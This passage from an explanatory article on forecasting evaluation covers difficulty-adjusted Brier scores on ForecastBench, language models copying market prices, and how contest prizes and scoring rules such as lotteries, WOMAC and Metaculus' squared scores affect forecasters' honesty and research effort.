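On market questions, the market price takes the place of the forecasts from Bo, who answers everything. If the price implies a 90% chance and the event doesn't happen, the market scores 0.81. A model that said 80% scores 0.64, which is very poor on its own but 0.17 better than the market. If the event does happen, the market scores 0.01 and the model scores 0.04, which is 0.03 worse. "Difficulty" here means how far the market price was from the outcome, so it can't be known until the question resolves.

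Murphy calculates that differences in question difficulty account for 62% of the variance in performance on a set of ForecastBench questions.

The institute tested its method on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew, including cases where the market and the forecasters found different questions hard. According to *The copier line*, the ranking by difficulty-adjusted Brier scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation was 0.81 for the peer score, 0.78 for an absolute version of the Brier skill score, and 0.64 for the raw Brier score. These results are good evidence that some correction for difficulty is much better than none, although the exact figures depend on how closely the simulated forecasters resemble real ones.

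Since March 2026, the leaderboard has converted the adjusted scores to a 0–100 scale called the Brier Index, on which always saying 50% earns 50 and higher is better. Its human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, the Good Judgment Project's name for roughly the top 2% of its volunteers. On market questions, their adjusted score is 0.0173 better than the market's. Their index on these questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, even though they had made their forecasts in July 2024. *The copier line* traces the fall to a 37% rise in average difficulty as more questions resolved. This rise doesn't affect rankings on a given day, but it makes comparing an April index with an August one misleading.

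### Copying the market price

Subtracting the market's score adjusts for difficulty, but it cannot show whether a forecaster worked anything out independently. ForecastBench's main leaderboard gives models the market price in their instructions, and Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied it. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. That was enough to rank it first among language models on market questions at the time, ahead of several newer ones.

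*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, proves that subtracting the market's score does not expose this. When all forecasters answer the same questions, the subtraction changes every total by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. When they answer different questions and the organiser uses a fixed-effects model, the question terms absorb the market's scores, and the ranking is again unchanged. The paper's analysis confirmed the first result in 25 ForecastBench rounds.

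It then measured how much better one could predict the outcomes from the price and a model's forecast together than from the price alone. For the models that ForecastBench runs in every round, adding the forecast improved the log score by about 0.001 per question, and this improvement did not grow between 2024 and 2026. For superforecasters, the improvement was about 0.09, but that figure comes from a single round with 23 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Systems from outside teams, which often do their own research, seemed to add somewhat more than the standard models, but the analysis calls this signal fragile.

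ForecastBench runs some of its own models on the same questions with and without the price in the instructions. *The copier line* reports that the typical model scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price, barely above the 50 for always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on average the models lowered their scores by departing from the price.

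Hiding the market price is becoming a less effective safeguard. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that human forecasts may reach a model through its training data or a search engine. Bastani and colleagues expect that more capable models could look up the relevant markets without being told to. A sponsor who only wants accurate probabilities need not mind, but one who wants new information would be paying for information that is already public.

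### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of human-like judgement.

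The institute tested the assumption that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-values, which measure how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large, ranged from 0.14 to 0.41. All are well above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the data are compatible with equal accuracy. A modest difference in either direction is also possible, because only 57 of the market questions that the superforecasters answered had resolved. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI systems being better. Less than a year earlier, the best language model was clearly behind, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081.

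The comparison depends heavily on the difficulty adjustment, because the humans forecast once, in July 2024, and the AI systems answered later questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* had already raised this problem in April 2026. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute agrees that its own extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

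*Not So Fast*, Good Judgment's reply to the July announcement, also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although earlier research found that teams do better, and that they had little chance to update their forecasts. These are fair objections to the claim that AI has matched superforecasters at their best. They do not show that the adjustment for difficulty is wrong, because no such adjustment could reveal how well the same people would have done as a team.

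Good Judgment also complains that the July announcement did not address copying. It cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market-based indicators. The company says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they put the chance of a cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. A single correct forecast of this kind is weak evidence, because someone who always rounds 92% up to 100% will also be right most of the time.

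The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. If humans and current AI systems answered the same questions, most of the extrapolation would be unnecessary.

### Most entries do worse than the market

*The copier line*, published under a pseudonym in August 2026, compares forecasters with the market instead of with each other. It covers 527 entries on the main leaderboard, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is needed because, with 527 tests, a few entries would appear to beat the market by luck alone.

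Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's. Each would pass an ordinary significance test on its own. The writer thinks it is fair to test them individually because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

Losing to the market in this test is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because the adjustment uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, while the models' instructions gave a price from ten days earlier. The older price had a Brier score of 0.084 and the newer one 0.077, so a model that copied the older price exactly would have trailed the market by about 0.008. Still, 204 of the 273 systems on the public leaderboard did no better than copying the older price.

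The analysis also tests whether subtracting the market's score favors easy or hard questions. It would favor neither if forecasters' scores worsened as much as the market's on harder questions. But when the market's Brier score was worse by 0.10, the average entry's was worse by only about 0.067, so subtracting the market's full score gives the average entry a bonus of about 0.033 for facing the harder question.

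Some of that pattern may come from surprises. When a 95% favourite loses, almost any more cautious forecast will beat the market, regardless of the forecaster's skill. So the writer also sorted the questions by how far the price was from 50%, which people could see in advance. Relative to the market, the average entry did best where the price was closest to 50%. The difference between that group and the one farthest from 50% was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' entire lead over the market.

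This supports the worry that scoring against the crowd just changes which questions forecasters are rewarded for choosing. If ForecastBench let entrants choose their questions, an ordinary system could improve its adjusted score considerably by skipping the near-certain ones, which make up about half of the market questions. ForecastBench largely prevents this by requiring entrants to answer nearly all the questions in a round. The mix of questions does not seem to have helped the superforecasters, since correcting for it widens their lead only slightly, from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

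An organiser could subtract about two thirds of the market's score instead of all of it, which would remove the bonus for the average entry. But the right fraction differs between forecasters, since the better entries showed a flatter pattern. The institute chose to subtract the full score so that a forecaster can rank above the market only by outperforming it. This rule is also easier to explain and defend.

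### Overlapping questions

Any adjustment for difficulty requires forecasters who answered some of the same questions, or at least a chain of forecasters linking them, and each link in the chain adds some error. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and shares no questions with the superforecasters of July 2024. Bastani and colleagues explain that the two can be compared only through other models that were active in between.

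A fixed-effects model also assumes that each forecaster's skill stays constant, but a language model's knowledge goes out of date. If an old language model kept answering questions and got steadily worse, part of its decline would be counted as an increase in question difficulty, and newer models would get too much credit. ForecastBench therefore leaves language models out of its difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past the end of their training data.

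When two forecasters share enough questions, the organiser can compare them on those alone, without estimating difficulty. Murphy did this for a new forecasting system, using two batches of ForecastBench questions. The new system scored 73.3 on the Brier Index over both batches, 2.8 points more than xAI's Grok 4.20, which scored 70.5. But Grok had answered only the first batch, which was harder for the new system too. On the questions they shared, the new system's lead was only 1.4 points and could easily have been luck. Another competitor, Foresight-32B, had answered only the easier second batch, and the new system's lead over it grew from 4.0 points to 5.6 when only shared questions were counted.

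It might seem simpler to choose a balanced set of easy and hard questions in the first place, but this can penalise good forecasters. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a test with questions about simulated worlds, works out what happens if the organiser picks questions so that the true chances of the events are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Say that such events originally had an average chance of 20%, and that a forecaster knows this but not how the organiser chose the questions. The honest forecast is 20% every time. Its average squared distance from the true chance is

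1/12 + (0.2 − 0.5)² ≈ 0.173,

while someone who ignorantly says 50% every time averages 1/12, or about 0.083. Choosing questions by features that forecasters can see, such as the topic or the time until resolution, does not have this effect. An organiser can also give the chosen questions weights that restore the original mix.

### Keeping forecasters from influencing the difficulty estimate

Subtracting an estimate of a question's difficulty from a forecaster's score keeps honest reporting the best policy only if forecasters cannot change the estimate. If the estimate comes from other people's scores, a forecaster can make a question look harder by lowering those scores. In the crudest method, which Sempere and Lawsen describe, the forecaster opens puppet accounts and uses them to enter bad forecasts on the questions they have answered. The two novices who lifted Cy to first place could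 have been accounts that Cy opened.

Those novices didn't affect the fixed-effects model, but a better-designed puppet would distort its results. Suppose one extra account copies Bo's answer to the hard question, scoring 0.22, and deliberately answers the easy one badly, scoring 0.62. Two accounts have now answered both questions. Bo's score was 0.16 worse on the hard question than on the easy one, while the puppet's was 0.40 better. The model averages these differences, which makes the hard question appear 0.12 easier than the easy one. Cy then appears to be 0.20 better than Ana, instead of 0.08 worse. With hundreds of honest forecasters, one puppet would make little difference, so the danger is greatest on questions that few people answer.

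Withholding their reasoning has a similar effect for forecasters and breaks no rules. Those who explain their reasoning help their rivals, which improves the crowd's score and shrinks their own lead. Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of the ten top-ranked forecasters on Metaculus had commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they answered. One top-ten forecaster reported commenting less because they realised it was better for them not to share.

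A market price is harder to move than the average forecast of a few volunteers, but it can still be moved. Sempere and Lawsen describe a 2017 poll from an obscure firm that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a Stabenow win fell from 78 cents to as little as 63 before recovering to 70. The firm denied trying to move the market. If a contest had used that price to measure difficulty and Stabenow had won, a forecaster who stayed at 90% would have had a lead of 0.127 over the lowest price, compared with 0.038 over the original price.

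Heavily traded markets are the safest source of difficulty estimates, though they cover only questions that people want to bet on. For other questions, an organiser can leave a forecaster's own answers out of the estimate, as the peer score does, and hide the crowd's forecast until forecasters have committed to their own. Neither step stops people from using puppet accounts, so a contest with large prizes also has to verify its entrants' identities.

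## What happens when scores decide ranks and prizes?

Most contests rank forecasters by score and give prizes to those at the top. Someone who wants a prize cares about the chance of finishing ahead of the others, and the forecast that maximizes that chance often differs from what they actually believe.

### Beating one rival

Suppose two people forecast a single yes/no question, and whoever has the better Brier score wins 100 dollars. The first thinks yes has an 80% chance and expects the second to say 90%. If the first forecaster says 80%, they win only if the answer is no, which they think has a 20% chance. If they say 95%, they win if the answer is yes, so their chance of winning rises to 80%. Their expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to about 0.18, but they lose no money for that. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) uses this pair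 of beliefs to show how a prize for the best score undermines a proper scoring rule.

With a third entrant, the best forecaster may have no chance of winning with an honest forecast. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can win only by giving a more extreme forecast than one of them, such as 0% or 100%, which gives her a 50% chance.

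In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) studied forecasters who receive a proper score but also care about beating a rival. Their best strategy is typically to exaggerate their probabilities towards 0% or 100%. A decision maker who knows how much the forecasters care about winning can partly undo the exaggeration.

Contestants do behave this way. In 2017, Andrew Landgraf won a contest to predict US college basketball games, held on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish. Witkowski and colleagues point out that this kind of work also takes time away from improving the forecasts.

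*Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) analyzes contests in which contestants sufficiently outnumber the possible combinations of outcomes. If everyone settles on a fixed strategy that they can't improve on, they all forecast 0% or 100% on every question, and at least one of them picks each combination. The winner is someone who happened to pick the right combination, so their forecasts reveal very little about the true probabilities. Ten yes/no questions have 1,024 combinations and 50 have about a million billion, so this result applies only to short contests.

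Exaggeration does not necessarily make the crowd's forecast worse. Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts, presumably because simple averages are too cautious. But there are better ways to combine forecasts, and these can make good use of honest reports.

### How often does the best forecaster win?

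Luck can decide a contest even if everyone is honest. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares someone who knows the true probabilities with someone whose forecasts are ten percentage points off, on questions with a true probability of 50%. The error worsens the second person's average Brier score by 0.01. Luck typically moves their score on a single question by 0.1 in either direction, but its effect on their average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, to 0.01 after 100 questions and 0.005 after 400. The worse forecaster therefore has about a 16% chance of winning over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400.

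These chances add up when there are many rivals. Suppose the questions are 100 coin flips and twenty rivals each say 40% or 60% at random. Each rival has roughly a one in seven chance of beating a forecaster who correctly says 50% every time, so the chance that at least one of them does is about 95%.

Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a contest with 300 people and 100 questions whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. The contestants' typical errors were spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. When two contestants were compared head to head, one whose typical error was ten points smaller than the opponent's won about 90% of the time. Yet the tournament's winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate ones never won.

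The best contestants all gave nearly the same forecasts, so they got nearly the same score. The forecasts of less accurate contestants were scattered around the true probabilities, and a few of these contestants happened to err in the right direction on most questions. When Aldous gave everyone larger errors, from 15 to 45 points, the most accurate contestants became the most likely to win, though by a smaller margin than one might expect.

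The simulation probably overstates the problem, because it assumes that contestants make independent errors. As Aldous acknowledges, people who rely on the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction, so luck creates smaller differences between their scores. The Good Judgment Project's superforecasters also stayed accurate in the years after their selection, which would be hard to explain if tournaments mostly picked lucky people.

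MacKay suggests that in a contest with about 100 questions, a winner who leads by more than 0.02 in average Brier score is almost certainly the best forecaster. MacKay won the University of York mathematics department's forecasting tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup by 0.002, and concludes that this was probably luck.

### Leaders hedge and stragglers gamble

With a few matches left in that tournament, MacKay switched to more cautious forecasts to protect a lead. These turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities, which the second-placed player had been submitting throughout. The department later adopted the log score, but some players still staked everything on a single outcome near the end and finished with a score of minus infinity.

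*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that these distortions can persist even in contests with many questions when one forecaster is far better than the rest, contrary to what many people had assumed. Suppose an expert knows which answer is more likely on each of 100 questions, and that it has a 70% chance of being right. The rivals know nothing and always say 50%. If the expert says 70%, the expert wins as long as fewer than 40 of the likelier answers turn out wrong, which has about a 98% chance. Saying 60% instead raises the chance of winning to about 99.9%, because the expert then wins as long as fewer than 45 are wrong.

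The paper shows that an expert who moves their forecasts halfway towards those of uninformed rivals can do better than with any nearly honest strategy, however many questions there are. The expert gains little, because they would almost certainly have won anyway, but the organiser gets forecasts that are ten points off.

Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants stay nearly honest when each is unsure what the other will report and has roughly a 20% to 80% chance of winning. Each small improvement in score then raises the chance of winning by nearly the same amount, so a contestant can concentrate on the score. The remaining distortion shrinks with the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes 16 times as many questions. But a long contest may also show which contestant is better, and then neither has a reason to stay honest.

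With three or more good forecasters, each has to beat the best of the others to win. This usually takes some luck, so exaggeration becomes worthwhile again. Monroe and colleagues suggest revealing less on the leaderboard, so that contestants don't know when they are far ahead or behind. MacKay proposes collecting every forecast before the contest starts, but contestants then can't update their forecasts as news comes in.

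### Drawing lots for the prize

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if it picks the winner without any randomness. Their alternative is a lottery called ELF, in which more accurate forecasters have a better chance. On a single question with n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others),

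where the score is one minus the Brier score. These chances are never negative and always add up to 1. A forecaster can change only their own score, and their chance of winning rises in a straight line with it. Because the score is proper, the honest report gives the best chance. In the two-person example, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of the prize from saying 80% and a 49.4% chance from saying 95%.

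Setting each person's chance of winning by dividing their score by the total of everyone's scores rewards dishonesty. The total depends on the outcome, and a good score gives a larger share when the total is low. In the 2018 version of their paper, Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two people who both believe an event has a 90% chance. If one reports 80% while the other reports 90%, the first person's chance of winning rises from 50% to 50.9%.

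When there are several questions, the organiser can average each forecaster's chances of winning across them and then hold a single draw. Forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe, even if the questions are related. But adding questions doesn't make the choice of winner reliable. On a long series of coin flips, someone who correctly says 50% every time has only a 62.5% chance of beating someone who always says heads is certain.

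A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate draw for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most draws. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. However, the proof that honest reporting is the best strategy requires forecasters to believe that the questions are unrelated. Suppose that every question will have the same answer, with an 80% chance that it is yes. One of two forecasters honestly says 80% on every question, and the other says 100%. If the answer is yes, the second forecaster has a 52% chance of winning each draw and, over enough questions, is almost sure to win more draws. Exaggerating therefore raises that forecaster's chance of winning the prize from 50% to nearly 80%.

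I-ELF also needs a very large number of questions. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning a single draw can exceed 2/n, even if they are perfect and everyone else is as wrong as possible. In that extreme case, with 100 forecasters and 100 questions, the perfect forecaster would win two draws on average, while at least one of the other 99 would probably win four or more by luck.

### A lottery that needs fewer questions

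Frongillo and colleagues propose a different lottery, in which each person's chance of winning is proportional to

exp(η × total score).

The organiser chooses η, which determines how strongly the lottery favours higher scores. If η is small, the chance of winning is almost linear in the score on any one question, so forecasters have little to gain from exaggerating. The paper proves that when η is below 0.25, a forecaster always does better by keeping their report within 4η of their true belief.

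The table applies the paper's formulas to a contest that should have at least a 95% chance of picking a good winner. A good winner is someone whose average squared distance from the true probabilities exceeds the best contestant's by at most 0.1.

| Method | Questions for 100 forecasters | Questions for 1,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins, assuming honesty | about 1,500 | about 2,000 |
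| Frongillo and colleagues' lottery | about 166,000 | about 212,000 |
| I-ELF | about 444,000 | about 5.6 million |

These question counts are enough even in the worst case, so a typical contest may need far fewer. Still, the basketball contest that Landgraf won had 442 entrants and the equivalent of only 2,278 yes/no questions. The number of questions needed for I-ELF grows slightly faster than the number of contestants, while the number needed for the newer lottery grows only with the logarithm of the number of contestants.

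To guarantee that forecasts stay within one percentage point of people's beliefs, as in the table, the organiser has to set η to 0.0025. But in a contest of ordinary length, such a small η makes the choice of winner almost random. Someone who outscored a single rival by 0.1 on each of 100 questions would have a 50.6% chance of winning. Setting η to 0.1 would raise this to 73%, but would only guarantee forecasts within 40 percentage points of beliefs. Frongillo and colleagues also note that contestants may still waste time on strategy, because the lottery only approximately ensures honest forecasts.

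Both lotteries treat the questions as independent. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) extends I-ELF to organisers who repeatedly choose whose forecasts to rely on. Under its method, forecasters do strictly best by reporting honestly, even if they plan several rounds ahead.

### Scoring forecasters against their best peers

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) know of no meaningful competition that has used either lottery, and suggest that organisers dislike leaving the choice of winner to chance. Their own method, WOMAC ("Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd"), uses no lottery. It tries to remove luck from the scores by comparing forecasts with an estimate of the true probability instead of with the outcome.

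To calculate a person's WOMAC penalty on a question, the organiser finds the other contestants with the best ordinary scores, averages their forecasts on that question, and squares the difference between that average and the person's forecast. In the tests, averaging the forecasts of roughly the top 5% of contestants worked best. Suppose an event with a true probability of 5% happens, after a good forecaster said 6% and the best peers averaged 4%. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.88, but the WOMAC penalty is only 0.0004.

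Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty can be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy, when the organiser scores forecasts against the true probabilities. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that contestants' errors are independent and symmetrical around the truth. Since no organiser knows the true probabilities, WOMAC uses the best peers' average instead, and the proof does not cover this version.

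The paper also tested whether WOMAC identifies skill, using data from the 2023 Astral Codex Ten contest and a US government forecasting competition. The first dataset had 1,683 people who answered all 50 questions, and the second had 304 people and 58 questions. The researchers repeatedly scored people on a random set of between 5 and 40 questions, then checked how well those scores predicted the same people's Brier scores on ten other questions. WOMAC scores were better predictors than ordinary Brier scores in both datasets. However, the contestants had not been competing under WOMAC, so the test can't show how they would respond to its incentives.

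People might try to predict what the best forecasters will say. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the method chooses those peers by how well they predicted real outcomes. That seems reasonable when everyone has similar information, but less so on an obscure question that only one person has researched. Suppose the best peers say 20%, and a specialist has good grounds for saying 90%. If the event happens, the specialist's Brier score is an excellent 0.01, but their WOMAC penalty is 0.49. A specialist who expected this would score better under WOMAC by saying 20%, so the method could discourage original work on hard questions.

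### Metaculus' squared scores

Metaculus divides its prize money among many forecasters. Since March 2024, each person's share has been proportional to the square of their summed peer scores, and people with a negative sum get nothing. If three people have sums of 100, 200 and 300, they receive 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14 of the money.

Squaring gives people a strong reason to answer more questions. Someone who answers twice as many equally well doubles their sum and earns up to four times as much. Extra points are also worth more to people who already have high sums. Five points add 1,025 to the square of a sum of 100, but 4,025 to the square of a sum of 400. Successful forecasters therefore have good reason to attempt hard questions even when they expect only a small gain, whereas a ranking by average score would encourage them to skip such questions.

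The drawback is that squaring also rewards luck. For any uncertain sum S,

expected value of S² = (expected value of S)² + variance of S.

If a tournament has m similar but unrelated questions, the first term grows with m² while the variance grows only with m, so luck matters most in short tournaments.

Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that each event has a 60% chance, while everyone else says 50%. An honest forecast earns a peer score of +18 if the event happens and −22 if it doesn't, for an average of +2. The table shows how much of the honest forecaster's expected squared sum comes from variance, and which forecast would earn the most money if given on every question. The last two columns account for the rule that negative sums earn nothing, and assume that the forecaster is too small a part of the contest to affect the total that determines everyone's shares.

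| Number of questions | Part of expected square due to variance | Most profitable forecast | Expected prize compared with honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% | 14 times as much |
| 10 | 91% | 83% | 3.5 times as much |
| 100 | 49% | 65% | 22% more |
| 1,000 | 9% | 60.5% | 0.5% more |

Metaculus calls its method "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions. That holds for very long tournaments, but with 100 questions a forecaster with a small advantage can still gain noticeably by exaggerating. The problem is smaller for forecasters who know much more than the crowd. If the forecaster correctly believed the probability was 80% instead of 60%, variance would account for only 8% of the expected square of the total score over 100 questions.

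The log score limits how much forecasters can safely exaggerate their confidence. Saying 99.9% when everyone else says 50% earns 69 points if the event happens and loses 621 if it doesn't. The honest forecaster in the table expects a total of about 200 points over a 100-question tournament, so one such loss would probably leave an exaggerating forecaster without a prize.

Related questions make luck more important, because ten questions that depend on the same election result may behave almost like one. Metaculus typically reduces the weight of questions highly correlated with others in the tournament. Its minimum prize also encourages gambling. In tournaments that end after 1 June 2025, Metaculus pays no prize below 50 dollars and gives the money to higher scorers. Someone on course for 40 dollars will get nothing unless their score improves, so they have little to lose by taking a risk.

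### Bonuses and the Brier Index

Squaring is one example of a wider problem. MacKay explains that a score is generally no longer proper after a nonlinear transformation (one whose graph is not a straight line). An employer who wants honest weather forecasts should therefore make the bonus proportional to the Brier score instead of paying it only when the score meets some standard. Suppose a forecaster gets a bonus for any Brier score below 0.1 and believes there is a 60% chance of rain. An honest forecast scores 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it doesn't, so it can't earn the bonus. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if it rains, so the forecaster believes it has a 60% chance of earning the bonus.

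The Brier Index on ForecastBench's leaderboard also uses a nonlinear transformation:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

If ForecastBench calculated the index for each question and then averaged the results, the square root would cancel the square in the Brier score and leave the linear score, which rewards people for claiming to be certain. A forecaster who believed an event was 60% likely would expect an index of 52 for reporting 60% and an index of 60 for reporting 100%.

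ForecastBench avoids most of this problem by averaging the difficulty-adjusted Brier scores before taking the square root. On a given set of questions, a better average Brier score then always produces a better index, so the transformation doesn't change the ranking. A small incentive to exaggerate remains, because the square root slightly rewards variation in the average. A forecaster who believes the probability is 60% on each of 100 questions would get the best expected index by forecasting about 60.1%.

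## How can a sponsor pay for research on the questions that matter?

A proper score gives forecasters a reason to do research, because better-informed forecasts earn better scores on average. Whether the reward covers the cost of the research depends on the question, the scoring rule and how much the sponsor pays for a good score.

Metaculus' old points system was poor at rewarding research. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports two writers' complaint that the scoring rule was proper but gave people the wrong incentives about whether to bet and how much effort to put in. On many questions, forecasters gained points even if they were as wrong as possible. Such points reward taking part but don't encourage research, because forecasters get them whether or not they have done any.

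### How much research can improve a score

The value of information is the expected improvement in a score or decision from learning something before acting. For the Brier score, it has a simple formula. Let p be the forecaster's probability before the research and P the probability they will hold afterwards, which they don't yet know. They expect a score of p(1 − p) if they answer now and the average of P(1 − P) if they do the research first. The average of P is p, since nobody can expect evidence to move their belief in a particular direction. The expected improvement is therefore

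p(1 − p) − E[P(1 − P)] = E[P²] − p² = Var(P).

Research is worth the variance of the forecaster's updated belief. An afternoon of reading that will move a forecaster from 50% to either 80% or 20% is worth 0.09, as in the earlier example. If the reading will move them only to 60% or 40%, it is worth 0.01.

The variance can't exceed p(1 − p), which it reaches when the research settles the question. This limit is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%. If it costs $20 to find out the answer for certain, a sponsor has to pay at least $80 per Brier point when the forecaster starts at 50%, and about $421 when they start at 95%. So research can improve a score the most on uncertain questions, where honest forecasters expect their worst scores. The same is true of the log score, though the contrast is weaker, with limits of 0.69 at 50% and 0.20 at 95%.

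Uncertainty alone doesn't make a question worth researching. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes instructions for an AI system to vet questions, partly by checking whether more research should lead to a different forecast. A fair coin flip fails this test because no research can help predict how the coin will land. A question about the future price of Bitcoin is acceptable because a forecaster has to work out the probability from option prices, though there is little more to learn after that.

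### A cost for each observation

*Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (Osband, 1989) considers a sponsor who cannot check how precise a forecast is or what it cost to make. The sponsor wants to minimise the combined cost of bad forecasts and payments to forecasters. Osband found that competition between forecasters tends to help much more than contracts that get them to reveal how expert they are.

Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, use a simple model in which a sponsor wants to know the probability that a biased coin will land heads tomorrow. The forecaster initially considers every possible bias equally likely, and can flip the coin today at a fixed cost per flip. A flip could represent asking one more person which of two advertisements they would click on.

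After n flips and k heads, the forecaster's probability of heads is q = (k + 1)/(n + 2). One more flip would change it slightly, and the variance of the new belief is q(1 − q)/(n + 3)². If the sponsor pays M dollars per Brier point and a flip costs c dollars, another flip is worthwhile as long as

M × q(1 − q)/(n + 3)² > c.

Suppose the sponsor pays 1,000 dollars per Brier point and each flip costs ten cents. The first flip raises the forecaster's expected payment by about 28 dollars. If heads and tails keep coming up about equally often, the 47th flip raises it by just over ten cents, and the 48th would add less than it costs. A forecaster who sees only heads stops after 19 flips, because q(1 − q) shrinks as the coin looks more lopsided.

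| Payment per Brier point | Flips of a coin that looks fair | Typical remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dollars | 47 | 7.1 percentage points |
| 4,000 dollars | 97 | 5.0 percentage points |
| 16,000 dollars | 197 | 3.5 percentage points |

The sponsor has to pay 16 times as much to halve the error, because halving the error takes four times as many flips and each doubling of the flips requires quadrupling the payment. Much of the extra money goes on early flips that the forecaster would have made for far less. The payment would not have to rise so steeply if one document could settle the question, but many forecasting problems do involve gathering many similar pieces of evidence.

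Neyman and colleagues use this model to compare scoring rules. To make the comparison fair, they scale every rule so that a forecaster who never flips expects nothing and one who knows the coin's bias exactly earns 1 on average. They then calculate an index,

∫ (x(1 − x)/R″(x))^(1/4) dx, for x from 0 to 1,

where R(x) is the expected payment to an honest forecaster who believes x, and R″(x) measures how sharply its graph curves. When flips are cheap, the forecaster's average error is proportional to this index, so lower is better. The log score has an index of 0.260 and the Brier score 0.279. The best possible rule has 0.253.

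Errors are therefore about 7% larger under the Brier score than under the log score. Because the error falls slowly as payments rise, a sponsor using the Brier score would have to pay about a third more to get the same accuracy. Switching from the log score to the best possible rule would save only another 10% or so, which is probably not worth having to explain an unfamiliar formula. The Brier score does about as well as the log score if the sponsor cares mainly about avoiding very large errors.

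The log score does well here because it pays roughly the same for the next flip whichever way the coin leans, while the Brier score pays less for flips of lopsided coins. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, use a different test, looking for the rule that gives the strongest incentive in the worst case under a limit on the expected payment. They also find that the log score is best for coin-like evidence. But the Brier score is best when the sponsor knows only that each new piece of evidence will move the forecast a little, because it rewards a small move of a given size equally wherever the forecast starts.

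### When payments have a floor and a ceiling

The log score's penalties are unlimited, but most sponsors can't collect money from people who forecast badly. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) ask in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* which rule best encourages research when every payment must fall between zero and some maximum. In their model, the forecaster makes a single choice about whether to do the research.

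If the maximum payment is 1,000 dollars and everyone starts at 50%, the best rule pays 1,000 dollars for any forecast on the right side of 50%, nothing for one on the wrong side, and 500 dollars for a forecast of exactly 50%. A graph of the expected payment against the forecaster's belief is V-shaped, with its lowest point at the starting belief. The table compares this rule with a payment of 1,000 × (1 − Brier score).

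| What research does to a 50% belief | Extra pay under the Brier score | Extra pay under the V-shaped rule |
|---|---|---|
| Moves it to 40% or 60% | 10 dollars | 100 dollars |
| Moves it to 20% or 80% | 90 dollars | 300 dollars |
| Settles the question | 250 dollars | 500 dollars |

The V-shaped rule adds up to ten times as much reward for research as the Brier score does, and the ratio is highest when the research yields only a weak clue. But if the starting belief is 95% and payments are capped at 1,000 dollars, the V-shaped rule can add at most 50 dollars for research that settles the question, and no proper rule can add more.

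A serious drawback of the V-shaped rule is that it pays the same for 51% as for 99%, so a forecaster who believes 60% loses nothing by claiming to be almost certain. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, and Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper rule fixes this. If the Brier score determines a tenth of the payment, research that moves a belief to 40% or 60% still earns 91 dollars, but a forecaster who believes 60% loses only about 15 dollars in expectation by saying 99%. To deter bluffing more strongly, a sponsor has to give up some of the incentive for research.

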